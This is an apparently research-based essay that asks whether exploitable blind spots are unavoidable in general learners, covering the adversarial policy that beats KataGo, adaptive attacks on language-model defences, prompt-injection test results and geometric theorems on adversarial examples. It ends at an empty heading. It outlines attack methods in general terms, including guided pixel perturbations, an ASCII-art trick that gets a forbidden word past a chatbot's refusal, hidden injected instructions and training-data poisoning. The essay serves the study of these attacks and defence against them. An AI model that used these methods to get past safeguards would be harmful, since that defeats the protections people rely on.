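# Are exploitable blind spots unavoidable in general learners?

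## What counts as an exploitable blind spot, and what would make one unavoidable

A blind spot in a learning system is a set of inputs or situations where the system fails but a competent judge would not. One of the clearest examples is in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet the second program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid.

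Researchers have found similar failures in image classifiers and language models, and there is reason to look for them in people too. Researchers still disagree about whether these failures are defects that better engineering will remove, or whether anything that learns broadly must have them. Much of that disagreement depends on what "exploitable", "general" and "unavoidable" mean.

### Adversaries and threat models

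A blind spot is exploitable if an adversary can find and use it, and gains enough from doing so to justify the effort and resources required. An adversary is a person, program or optimisation process that searches for inputs on which the learner fails. Failures that don't meet these conditions are still blind spots, but they aren't exploitable.

Whether an adversary can reach a failure depends on the threat model, which specifies what the adversary knows, what it may change and what resources it has. In the Go experiment, the attacking program could give KataGo's neural network any board position and see the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls this partial knowledge "gray-box" access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker may know nothing beyond the answers to its own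 queries. The attacking program could make only legal moves, and KataGo did not learn between games.

For images, the limit on what the attacker may change is usually a perturbation size, ε, which is the largest alteration allowed under a stated measure of distance. An adversarial example is an image altered within that limit so that the learner gets it wrong. Calling a system "robust" means little without a threat model, because a system that withstands a black-box attacker with a thousand queries may fail against a white-box attacker with a million.

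### Average-case and worst-case performance

Robustness is good performance on the worst input that the threat model allows. Ordinary test scores measure something else, namely performance on the average input. For a classifier *f* and an image *x* whose correct label is *y*, the two error rates are

average error = P[ *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ]

worst-case error = P[ some change δ, no larger than ε, gives *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* ]

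where P is the probability over images drawn at random. The second rate can never be lower than the first, because "no change" is among the changes allowed. It can be enormously higher. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell apart pairs of categories, such as aeroplanes and cats, in a standard collection of small photographs. The typical network labelled about 96% of unseen test images correctly. A small, deliberately chosen alteration existed for about 90% of them that made the network give the wrong answer.

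In games, the corresponding worst-case measure is exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to its best possible opponent, relative to optimal play. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, too many to compute exploitability exactly, but any opponent that systematically beats a program gives a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

Adversarial training is the most common attempt to close the gap between average-case and worst-case performance. Developers generate attacks on the learner, attach the correct responses, and train on the result, often over many rounds. NIST counts this among the most promising defences for classifiers, though it somewhat reduces accuracy. But the training set contains only attacks that the developers thought of or their software produced. An adaptive attack is designed or trained against the particular defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves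 Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero for attacks.

### Why a low error rate gives little protection

Suppose that each try at a learner has probability *p* of making it fail, independently of every other try. All *N* tries come to nothing with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one succeeds with probability

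1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an excellent error rate for most purposes, the expression gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 6,900 tries and a 95% chance after about 30,000. These are modest numbers for an automated attacker. The developer may see nothing wrong, because at the same error rate a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the mismatch in scale between evaluation and deployment. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day. A model that fails on one query in 10,000 would fail 100,000 times in every billion queries, even without an adversary.

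The formula assumes that every try has the same chance, but real tries differ. Jones and colleagues give each query its own failure probability, so the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Much of the risk then often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so an average over all queries is a poor guide to it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for any single problem or prompt, the chance that no try succeeds shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average success rate over many prompts can approach certainty much more slowly, following a power law, because a few prompts are very resistant.

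Test results for recent models show this unevenness. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its model Claude Opus 5 describes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. An attack tool made 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the tries succeeded. If every scenario had been equally weak, that rate would have produced at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but only 13 had one. Repeated tries still helped the attacker a great deal, since a success rate of about 1 in 180 per try led to a breach in a third of the scenarios, but they helped less than the simple formula predicts. Anthropic also points out that real attackers usually get fewer tries, because they do not know the target's exact set-up and repetition raises the risk of detection.

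These calculations assume blind search. An adversary who learns something from each failed try needs far fewer tries. For example, someone who randomly spins the dials of a lock with four dials of ten digits each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per try, and needs the 6,900 tries calculated above for an even chance of opening it. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit, 40 settings are enough to guarantee success.

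Neural networks often give attackers a clue like that click. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the network towards a wrong answer, and then change all the pixels accordingly. Sutton and colleagues compared this guided attack with random noise by taking each image whose classification the attack could change and trying 2,000 random alterations, up to twice the size of the smallest successful attack. At least one of the random alterations changed the classification for only 0.17% of these images. A developer who tested the classifier with noise alone would have thought it very stable.

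### Four readings of "unavoidable"

The claim that exploitable blind spots are unavoidable can mean at least four things:

- *Existence*: every learner of the relevant kind fails on some inputs.
- *Findability*: an adversary within the threat model can locate those failures.
- *Cheapness*: the adversary can do so at a cost that is small beside the gain.
- *Recurrence*: repairing the known failures produces new ones.

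A system can have failures that an adversary has almost no chance of finding. For example, a program might add numbers correctly except when one of them is a particular 40-digit number that its programmer picked at random and then forgot. An adversary who can only type in sums has roughly 1 chance in 10^40 per try, and guided search doesn't help, because near misses look the same as any other correct answer. An adversary who can read the source code would find the failure in a minute, so the threat model has to be specified before a failure can be called exploitable. Wang and colleagues knew before they began that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect play in Go is beyond any computer, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one.

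Finding a failure may also be possible but require a lot of computing. The strongest attack by Wang's team took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one data-centre graphics chip, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. A research group will use that much computing, but a hobbyist who wants to win a game online will not. Even so, KataGo is far less secure than a good cipher. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that would take more computing to break than current technology can deliver from one that would take only a few days of it. An attack can also be easier to reuse than to find. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

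An attack that takes little compute to find does not always return after a repair. An earlier attack on KataGo took only about 20 chip-days. It got the program, when playing without look-ahead search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule that forbade passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They later found the stronger attack against the program with this rule in place, but that attack also beats KataGo without the rule, so the repair did not create the weakness.

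Retraining has a less encouraging record. *Beyond the Board*, a follow-up from the same line of research, reports on three ways of hardening Go programs, two of which stopped the original attack. New attacks overcame all three, though they took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. These results leave open whether retraining creates new weaknesses or only uncovers old ones. If it only uncovers old ones, they could eventually run out.

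The type of repair also seems to matter. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, includes an attacker that rewrites its hostile text until it gets past the detector. If the detector is retrained, the attacker starts rewriting again. The defences that held up best restricted where the inputs to each of the model's actions could come from, without trying to recognise hostile text. Like the rule about passing, they remove an option from the system.

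Keeping the readings apart also resolves some apparent contradictions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and that Claude Opus 5 later recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Both can be true, because OpenAI's remark is about whether blind spots exist and recur, while the browser test measured whether attackers could find one in ten tries per scenario with the model's strongest safeguards switched on. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

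### What "sufficiently general" could mean

A general learner is a system, artificial or biological, that learns to act well across many tasks and unfamiliar inputs. There is no agreed threshold for how many tasks or how unfamiliar the inputs must be. The standard could be competence at many different tasks, good performance on inputs unlike anything in training, or the ability to cope with opponents who keep inventing new strategies. KataGo meets none of these well, since it plays only Go and learned by playing against copies of itself. Its failures therefore show that great skill at one task doesn't guarantee robustness, but they don't show whether generality would.

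Greater generality should help reduce exploitable blind spots. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that a copy of the program would find, but leave those that only a very different opponent would find. Training against more varied opponents should expose more of the remaining weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MAESTRO, which selects environments and co-players jointly so that an agent meets many combinations of them. A learner with several senses might also check one against another, just as a person who doubts a voice on the phone might ask for a video call.

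But every added ability also gives attackers another way in. NIST describes an attack in which a forbidden word, drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, gets past a chatbot that refuses the same word in plain English. A model that couldn't read such pictures would have been immune. The studies NIST reviews disagree about systems that combine images and text. Some found added resilience, while others found that attackers could use both channels at once. General capability doesn't reliably predict robustness either. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 29.7% of tries against Claude Mythos 5 and on 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. However, the success rate was only 3.7% against Claude Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Robustness appears to depend heavily on how developers train a model, and not only on how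 much it can do.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Only a theorem can show that failures exist in every learner of some class, including learners that nobody has built yet. Several such results rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. These theorems require assumptions about the data, the learner and the permitted changes that real systems may not satisfy. A proof that failures exist may also give an attacker no way to find them. Theorems can also address how much effort an attack takes, as they do in cryptography, but NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of security. Most defences are supported only by their success so far.

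Experiments provide the most direct evidence about whether a failure can be found and how much effort that takes. One successful attack proves that a failure can be found and sets an upper limit on the effort needed, and *AutoDojo* relies on this when it treats a single success as enough. Failed attacks prove much less. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what users will meet, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, and a cleverer attacker could raise that rate. Experiments can also test whether failures recur after several rounds of repair, but they can't cover every possible round.

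Observation in the field is the best evidence of what attackers do and how much effort they are willing to make. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which takes almost no effort, and had not used optimisation. An absence of attacks in the field is much harder to interpret. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, none of them had exploited the weaknesses that a purpose-built attacker found.

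## The argument from high-dimensional geometry

The most general argument that blind spots are unavoidable comes from geometry. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, every classifier has an adversarial example close to almost every input. The proofs rely on a property of spaces with very many dimensions, so they apply regardless of how the classifier works or was trained.

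A digital image is a point in a high-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each brightness value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a point in 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides the space into regions, one per label, and an image has an adversarial example if a nearby point lies in a region with the wrong label.

### Concentration of measure

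On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip 0.1 radian wide (about 6 degrees) just south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same hemisphere and strip cover more than 99.9%. This happens because the squared coordinates of any point on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, each is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. Height above or below the equator is one of those coordinates, so almost the whole surface lies within 0.1 radian of the equator.

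Every set that covers half of a high-dimensional sphere, whatever its shape, lies within a short step of nearly every point, just as a hemisphere does. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which the mathematician Paul Lévy proved for the sphere. By this inequality, a hemisphere gains the least area of all sets covering half the sphere when each expands by the same distance. A set of scattered patches has more edge and gains more. This effect is called concentration of measure, and it also occurs in many other high-dimensional spaces.

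The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor substitute for a guided attack. In *n* dimensions, a random step typically covers only about 1/√*n* of its length in any particular direction, including toward the nearest boundary. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of random noise crossing a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions increases.

### The sphere theorem

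*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses concentration of measure to prove a theorem about classifiers. The simplest version of the theorem places the inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and measures distance along its surface, in radians. It considers a label *c* that the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. Any classifier with two or more labels has at least one such label. The proof has five steps.

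1. Let *R* be the region that the classifier labels *c*. Since *R* covers at most half of the sphere, everything outside *R* covers at least half.
2. Expand the outside by ε, which means adding to it every point of *R* that lies within ε of it.
3. By the isoperimetric inequality, the expanded set is at least as large as a hemisphere expanded by ε. A known estimate puts that at no less than 1 − √(π/8)·exp(−(*n*−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
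4. An input from class *c* is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly and no step of length ε or less leads out of *R*. Safe points therefore lie beyond the expanded set and cover at most √(π/8)·exp(−(*n*−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
5. The inputs of a class need not fill the sphere evenly. Let *V* be the peak density of class *c*, relative to a uniform spread over the whole sphere. A patch of the sphere can hold at most *V* times the share of the class that its area alone would suggest.

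So a random input from class *c* is either mislabelled from the start or within ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

1 − *V*·√(π/8)·exp(−(*n*−1)ε²/2)

If a class fills half the sphere evenly, *V* is 2. With ε at 0.1 radian in 1,000 dimensions, the exponential is about 0.0068 and the bound is 0.9915, so at least 99.1% of the class is mislabelled or attackable. In 10 dimensions, the exponential is about 0.96 and the bound is about −0.2, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative.

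| Dimensions | Guaranteed share mislabelled or attackable (*V* = 2, ε = 0.1) | Value of *V* above which the guarantee disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 1.7 |
| 100 | 23.6% | 2.6 |
| 500 | 89.6% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 236 |

The theorem counts a step as an attack whenever the new label differs from the class of the original input, even if the new label is right. Suppose that two classes fill the northern and southern hemispheres and that a classifier labels every point correctly. By the theorem, at least 99.1% of each class is still "attackable". But each attack moves the input across the equator into the other class, where a competent judge would change the label too, so it doesn't reveal a blind spot. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves more generally that an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole space, and can have them only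 where the data leave gaps.

### From the sphere to images

Real images do not lie on a sphere. If every brightness value runs from 0 to 1, they lie in a cube with *n* dimensions. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues measure a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Again the classifier must give the label to at most half of the space. The guaranteed share is then

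1 − *U*·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where *U* is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. (The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof.)

This formula does not include the number of dimensions, *n*, but the cube's diagonal is √*n*, so it grows as dimensions are added. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the diagonal is 388. If a class fills half the cube evenly, at least 98.6% of it is either already mislabelled or can be mislabelled by a change of length 1 or less. Spread evenly over the whole image, a change of length 1 alters each value by 1/388, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

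An adversary who may change only a few values, but by any amount, does almost as well. The theorem for this case guarantees a share of 1 − 2*U*·exp(−*k*²/*n*) when *k* values are altered. In the same class of images, altering about 950 of the 150,528 values is enough to reach 99%. Choosing the wrong label in advance also adds little to the distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that it adds at most about √(ln(1/*v*)/π), where *v* is the share of the cube with that label. For a label that covers a thousandth of the cube, this is at most about 1.5 in any number of dimensions.

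The cube theorem is much weaker for the threat model that most experiments use, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. At a common limit of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, its lower bound on the share of vulnerable images is negative for every class, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't help much, because some classifiers do resist such changes. For example, a classifier that labels an image by whether its first pixel is darker than 0.5 splits the cube in half. If the images fill the cube evenly, an adversary with a limit of 8/255 can change the label of only about 6% of them. The guarantee is stronger when each label covers little of the cube. For a class that evenly fills a region covering one thousandth of the cube, a tighter version of the theorem guarantees that at least about 23% of the images are vulnerable at the same limit.

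### Classifiers that already make mistakes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a theorem that avoids the problem that altering an input can change its correct label. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input. They assume that the classifier already makes some errors, say on 1% of inputs, and that the data distribution has concentration of measure.

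Let *E* be the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. Because *E* is not tiny, by concentration at least half of all inputs lie within a short distance of it. Applying concentration again to that half shows that nearly all inputs lie within a slightly longer distance of *E*. So an adversary can push almost any input into *E* with a small change. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a 1,000-dimensional sphere and the classifier errs on 1% of them, then 99% of inputs lie within about 0.15 radian of an error. Designers can choose where the errors go, but no arrangement can keep more than 1% of inputs farther than that from an error.

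Earlier proofs covered particular spaces. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied data on two concentric spheres and linked a classifier's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Fawzi and colleagues (2018) considered images that a smooth generator produces from Gaussian noise, and showed that nearby noise vectors produce nearby images. Dohmatob (2018) also used concentration of measure to prove that adversarial examples exist in certain spaces. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues covers the spaces that Gilmer and Fawzi studied, though with weaker constants. It also applies to any input made up of *n* independent parts, where an adversary only needs to change a number of parts proportional to √*n*.

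### Classes packed into small regions

The obvious objection is that real classes are not spread out across the space. In the sphere example with 1,000 dimensions, the guarantee disappears once *V* exceeds about 236. A class exceeds that density if it occupies less than 1/236 of the sphere, which happens easily in many dimensions. In the cube, for example, if each of 1,000 pixel values avoids the darkest 0.5% of its range, the class fits into 0.995^1000 of the cube, or less than 1%. Its density *U* is then about 150, which is too high for the guarantee to hold for a change of length 1. A somewhat longer change would restore the guarantee in this mild case, but natural images avoid far more of the cube.

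When two classes are well separated, the sphere theorem shows how tightly the data must cluster, but it does not prove that classifiers are vulnerable. Suppose the classes lie more than 2ε apart, so that a step of length ε never turns a member of one into a member of the other. A classifier that labels everything within ε of the first class as the first class, and everything else as the second, resists every such step. The theorem would rule out this classifier if both classes had a *V* below about 236, so at least one must have a *V* of about 236 or more.

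Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out this relation in general. They call such classes "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is a different property with the opposite implication. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localised".

Pal and colleagues' first theorem is that robustness requires localisation. Suppose a classifier in *n* dimensions withstands every change of length up to ε on all but a share δ of inputs. Then at least one class has all but δ of its members inside a set of volume at most *C*·exp(−*n*ε), where *C* is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. The safe inputs are those left after removing an outer layer of thickness ε from this region, and in high dimensions that layer contains nearly all of the volume. Removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of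 radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions leaves 0.9^1000 of its volume, or less than one part in 10^45. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem extends the argument from balls to regions of any shape.

Localisation alone is not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set, and no classifier could then tell them apart. The second theorem therefore also requires separation. If all but a share δ of each class lies in that class's own set, and at most a share γ lies within 2ε of other classes' sets, then there is a classifier that fails under attack on at most δ + γ of inputs. This classifier extends each set by ε, removes any overlaps, and assigns each remaining region the label of its class.

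Their example uses the same sphere as Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies entirely within 0.1 radian of a point *P*, with a density that rises steeply towards *P* and has no upper limit. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound gives no guarantee here, since *V* is infinite, and a single flat cut around *P* makes a robust classifier. The density of the first class exactly offsets the sphere's smaller area close to *P*, so the distances of its members from *P* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 radian. A step of 0.01 radian can therefore take only a tenth of them across the cut. It can take an even smaller share of the other class across, because in many dimensions nearly all of its members lie about a quarter of the way round the sphere from *P*.

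Shafahi and colleagues foresaw part of this reply. If images lie on an infinitely thin sheet inside the cube, *U* is infinite, but adding a little random noise to each pixel thickens the sheet enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem still guarantees little, because in thousands of dimensions the thickened sheet has an extremely small volume and *U* remains enormous. The researchers also mention a classifier that may answer "don't know". The theorem doesn't cover such a classifier if it labels only small regions around the data, although an adversary could still disable it by altering ordinary images so that it answers "don't know".

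### Measurements on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real classes are, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures by ten image generators, each set reduced to several resolutions. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all of its images. They wrote this volume as exp(−λ*n*). If real classes were as spread out as the impossibility theorems require, λ would be close to zero. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, and it also rose with resolution for the other two collections.

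At 64 by 64 pixels, the seeds have an average λ of 1.82. The cube theorem guarantees nothing about such a class unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π, or 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks at that resolution succeed with mean squared changes below 0.001. The volume estimates are rough because the team had to generate tens of thousands of extra images by flipping, rotating and cropping a few hundred originals, but only a very large error in λ could account for the difference.

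That argument defeats the theorems that compare a class with an even spread over the cube, but not the theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues. Their theorem assumes concentration of measure in the data distribution itself, which can hold even if the data occupy a tiny part of the cube. The result by Fawzi and colleagues also survives, since a generator can turn widely spread noise into tightly localised images.

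Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on data in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Given an error rate, they looked for the set containing that share of images that grows least when expanded by ε. If even the best set grows to cover nearly all images, no classifier with that error rate can be robust. If some set grows only a little, a classifier that made its mistakes there would be fairly robust. Nobody can check every possible set, so they searched among sets of a simple form. For limits on the change to each pixel, they found the densest clusters of training images, covered them with high-dimensional boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, so that the errors fall on unusual images. They proved that the result approaches the true minimum as the number of boxes and images grows, if the number of images grows fast enough.

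On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they found an error region that held 5.94% of test images and grew to 18.13% when the adversary could change each pixel value by 8/255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a region holding 1.15% grew to 7.24% under a limit of 0.3, which is nearly a third of the full brightness range. They also matched the error rates of robust networks that other teams had trained:

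| Images and permitted change | Constructed error region: errors before and after attack | Trained robust network: errors before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

For MNIST with a per-pixel limit, the trained network came close to the constructed region. In the other two rows it did far worse, and concentration of measure cannot account for the difference. The true limits may be lower still, because the search finds a good error region but not necessarily the best one. However, a network that made mistakes only in the constructed region would have to label every other image correctly, including altered images close to the boundary between classes. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that learning such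 a classifier may be very difficult or even infeasible.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### When the best classifier is robust and the trained one is not

Nobody knows the true distribution of ordinary photographs, so when a network fails on them, it is hard to tell whether the task is impossible or the network learned badly. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by generating images from distributions they knew. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes of real pictures, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. Each model approximates a curved, low-dimensional surface of images with many flat pieces and a little noise around them. They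 drew new, slightly blurry images from the two models. Since they knew the exact probability of every image under each model, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class and is at least as accurate as any other classifier.

They proved that the robustness of this optimal classifier depends on symmetry between the classes. If two classes form round clouds of equal width that are narrow compared with the distance *d* between their centres, the optimal classifier withstands nearly every change shorter than *d*/2, regardless of the number of dimensions. A similar result holds for the curved sheets if the noise around them is equally small in both classes.

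An optimal classifier can be vulnerable when the classes are asymmetric, with one extremely thin in some direction and the other not. A tiny move in that direction makes an image from the thin class almost impossible under that class's model but only unlikely under the other's, so the classifier changes its answer. This can happen even in two dimensions. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimensionality is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability.

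Researchers built 15 symmetric datasets, 12 of faces and 3 of digits, and trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on them. In all 15 cases the network was accurate but easy to fool, even though the optimal classifier was robust. On the smiling faces, fooling the optimal classifier took a change with an average length of 3.14, which visibly alters the face. Fooling the network took a change of only 0.86, which is almost impossible to see. Making the networks wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did increasing the number of training images to a million.

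A much older method, the support vector machine with a radial basis function, was harder to fool on the same data. It compares a new image with stored training images and keeps the gap between the classes as wide as it can. Fooling it on the smiling faces took an average change of 2.23. This shows that a robust classifier could be learned from this finite set of examples, so the networks' weakness came from how they learned.

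The results on real photographs are less decisive. The support vector machine was again harder to fool than the networks, both on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, but on CIFAR-10 it was also about 7% less accurate on average. Real classes may contain the asymmetries that the artificial ones lack, in which case the most accurate classifier might be fragile. Still, these experiments rule out the claim that fragility is inevitable for high-dimensional images whatever their distribution.

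### Resolution and vulnerability

Attacks do get easier as images get larger, which is puzzling if geometry is not the whole explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks at four resolutions, using four architectures with and without defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The required change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the generated pictures as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They leave open whether the cause is geometry combined with the data, or the design of the networks.

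An earlier result suggests that learning plays a large part. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limits unchanged if the perturbation size is scaled to match. Yet networks with ordinary training became far easier to fool as the digits grew. Networks with adversarial training followed the predicted scaling, and Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the fundamental limit. The second row of the table above is evidence against this, since concentration would permit a far more robust digit classifier under the same kind of limit.

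For natural photographs, a simple argument points in the same direction. A classifier for 400-by-400 images could first average each image down to 64 by 64 and then apply a robust low-resolution classifier. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so fooling the combination takes at least as much distortion as fooling the low-resolution classifier alone. Higher resolution therefore doesn't have to make classifiers more fragile. At most it can encourage fragility, because relying on fine detail improves accuracy on clean images but gives an adversary more to alter. This argument doesn't establish how much accuracy a robust classifier must give up.

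Image variety matters as well as size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST digit enlarged to 56 by 56 has 3,136, but Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classifier much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to the photographs being more varied, and therefore less localised, than the digits. More recent theory also covers particular types of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, applies the geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

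### What the theorems leave out

Every theorem in this line of work is about whether adversarial examples exist, not whether an attacker can find them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds this distinction into a general theory. Shafahi and colleagues point out that finding an adversarial example might take too much computing even where one is certain to exist. That difficulty gives ordinary image networks little protection against guided attacks, but it could matter for other designs.

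The theorems also cover only small changes to an input that the classifier would otherwise handle well. They don't cover the attack on KataGo, because there is no natural ε for how far a game may stray from ordinary play. An instruction hidden in a web page can likewise be of any length. The positive results have the same restriction. The robust classifier that Pal and colleagues construct has guaranteed labels only within ε of the small sets where the data lie. Its labels elsewhere are arbitrary, so an adversary who may submit any input could choose one outside the guaranteed region.

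Concentration of measure does apply to a different kind of attack, in which the adversary alters the training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues treated a training set of *m* independent examples as a single point in a very large space. They proved that if a learner already has a small but not negligible probability of failing on a chosen test input, an adversary can make it fail there almost every time by replacing roughly √*m* of the examples, or about a thousand in a million. The replacements are all correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. But the adversary must see the whole training set before choosing what to replace.

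A robust classifier may exist even if no one can learn it. Pal and colleagues assume full knowledge of the distribution in their existence proof, and they give no general method for finding the classifier from examples. They note that their theorems are compatible with other proofs that finding one can be computationally hard. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks that did not learn a robust solution, although one existed.

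## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and model size

Even where a robust classifier exists, it may not be worth building. It may be less accurate than a fragile classifier on ordinary inputs, or need more training data, a larger network or more computing. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy by comparing clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly, with robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack.

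### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which standard and robust accuracy conflict even with unlimited training data. In an illustrative version, each input belongs to class +1 or −1 and consists of 10,001 numbers, called features. The first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 70% of the time. Each of the other 10,000 equals 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time.

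Averaging the 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.02 times the label but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.04. Shifting each weak feature by 0.04 against the label moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02 times the label, and the accuracy of the average falls to 2.3%. The same shift can't turn a first feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 70% accuracy under attack, but it is no more accurate without one.

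No classifier can avoid this trade-off. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look like those of an ordinary −1 input. To label almost all ordinary −1 inputs correctly, a classifier must follow the weak features even when the first feature indicates +1, so it also labels the attacked +1 inputs −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean error rate *δ* has a robust accuracy of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the first feature agrees with the label. When *p* is 0.7, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 23%, and one with 80% clean accuracy has at most 47%.

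They call the first feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Non-robust features help predict the label, so ordinary training rewards a classifier for using them. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, which may explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In Go, by contrast, winning and robustness don't conflict, since perfect play would achieve both.

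Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in simple classifiers for handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

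### Are real classes separated?

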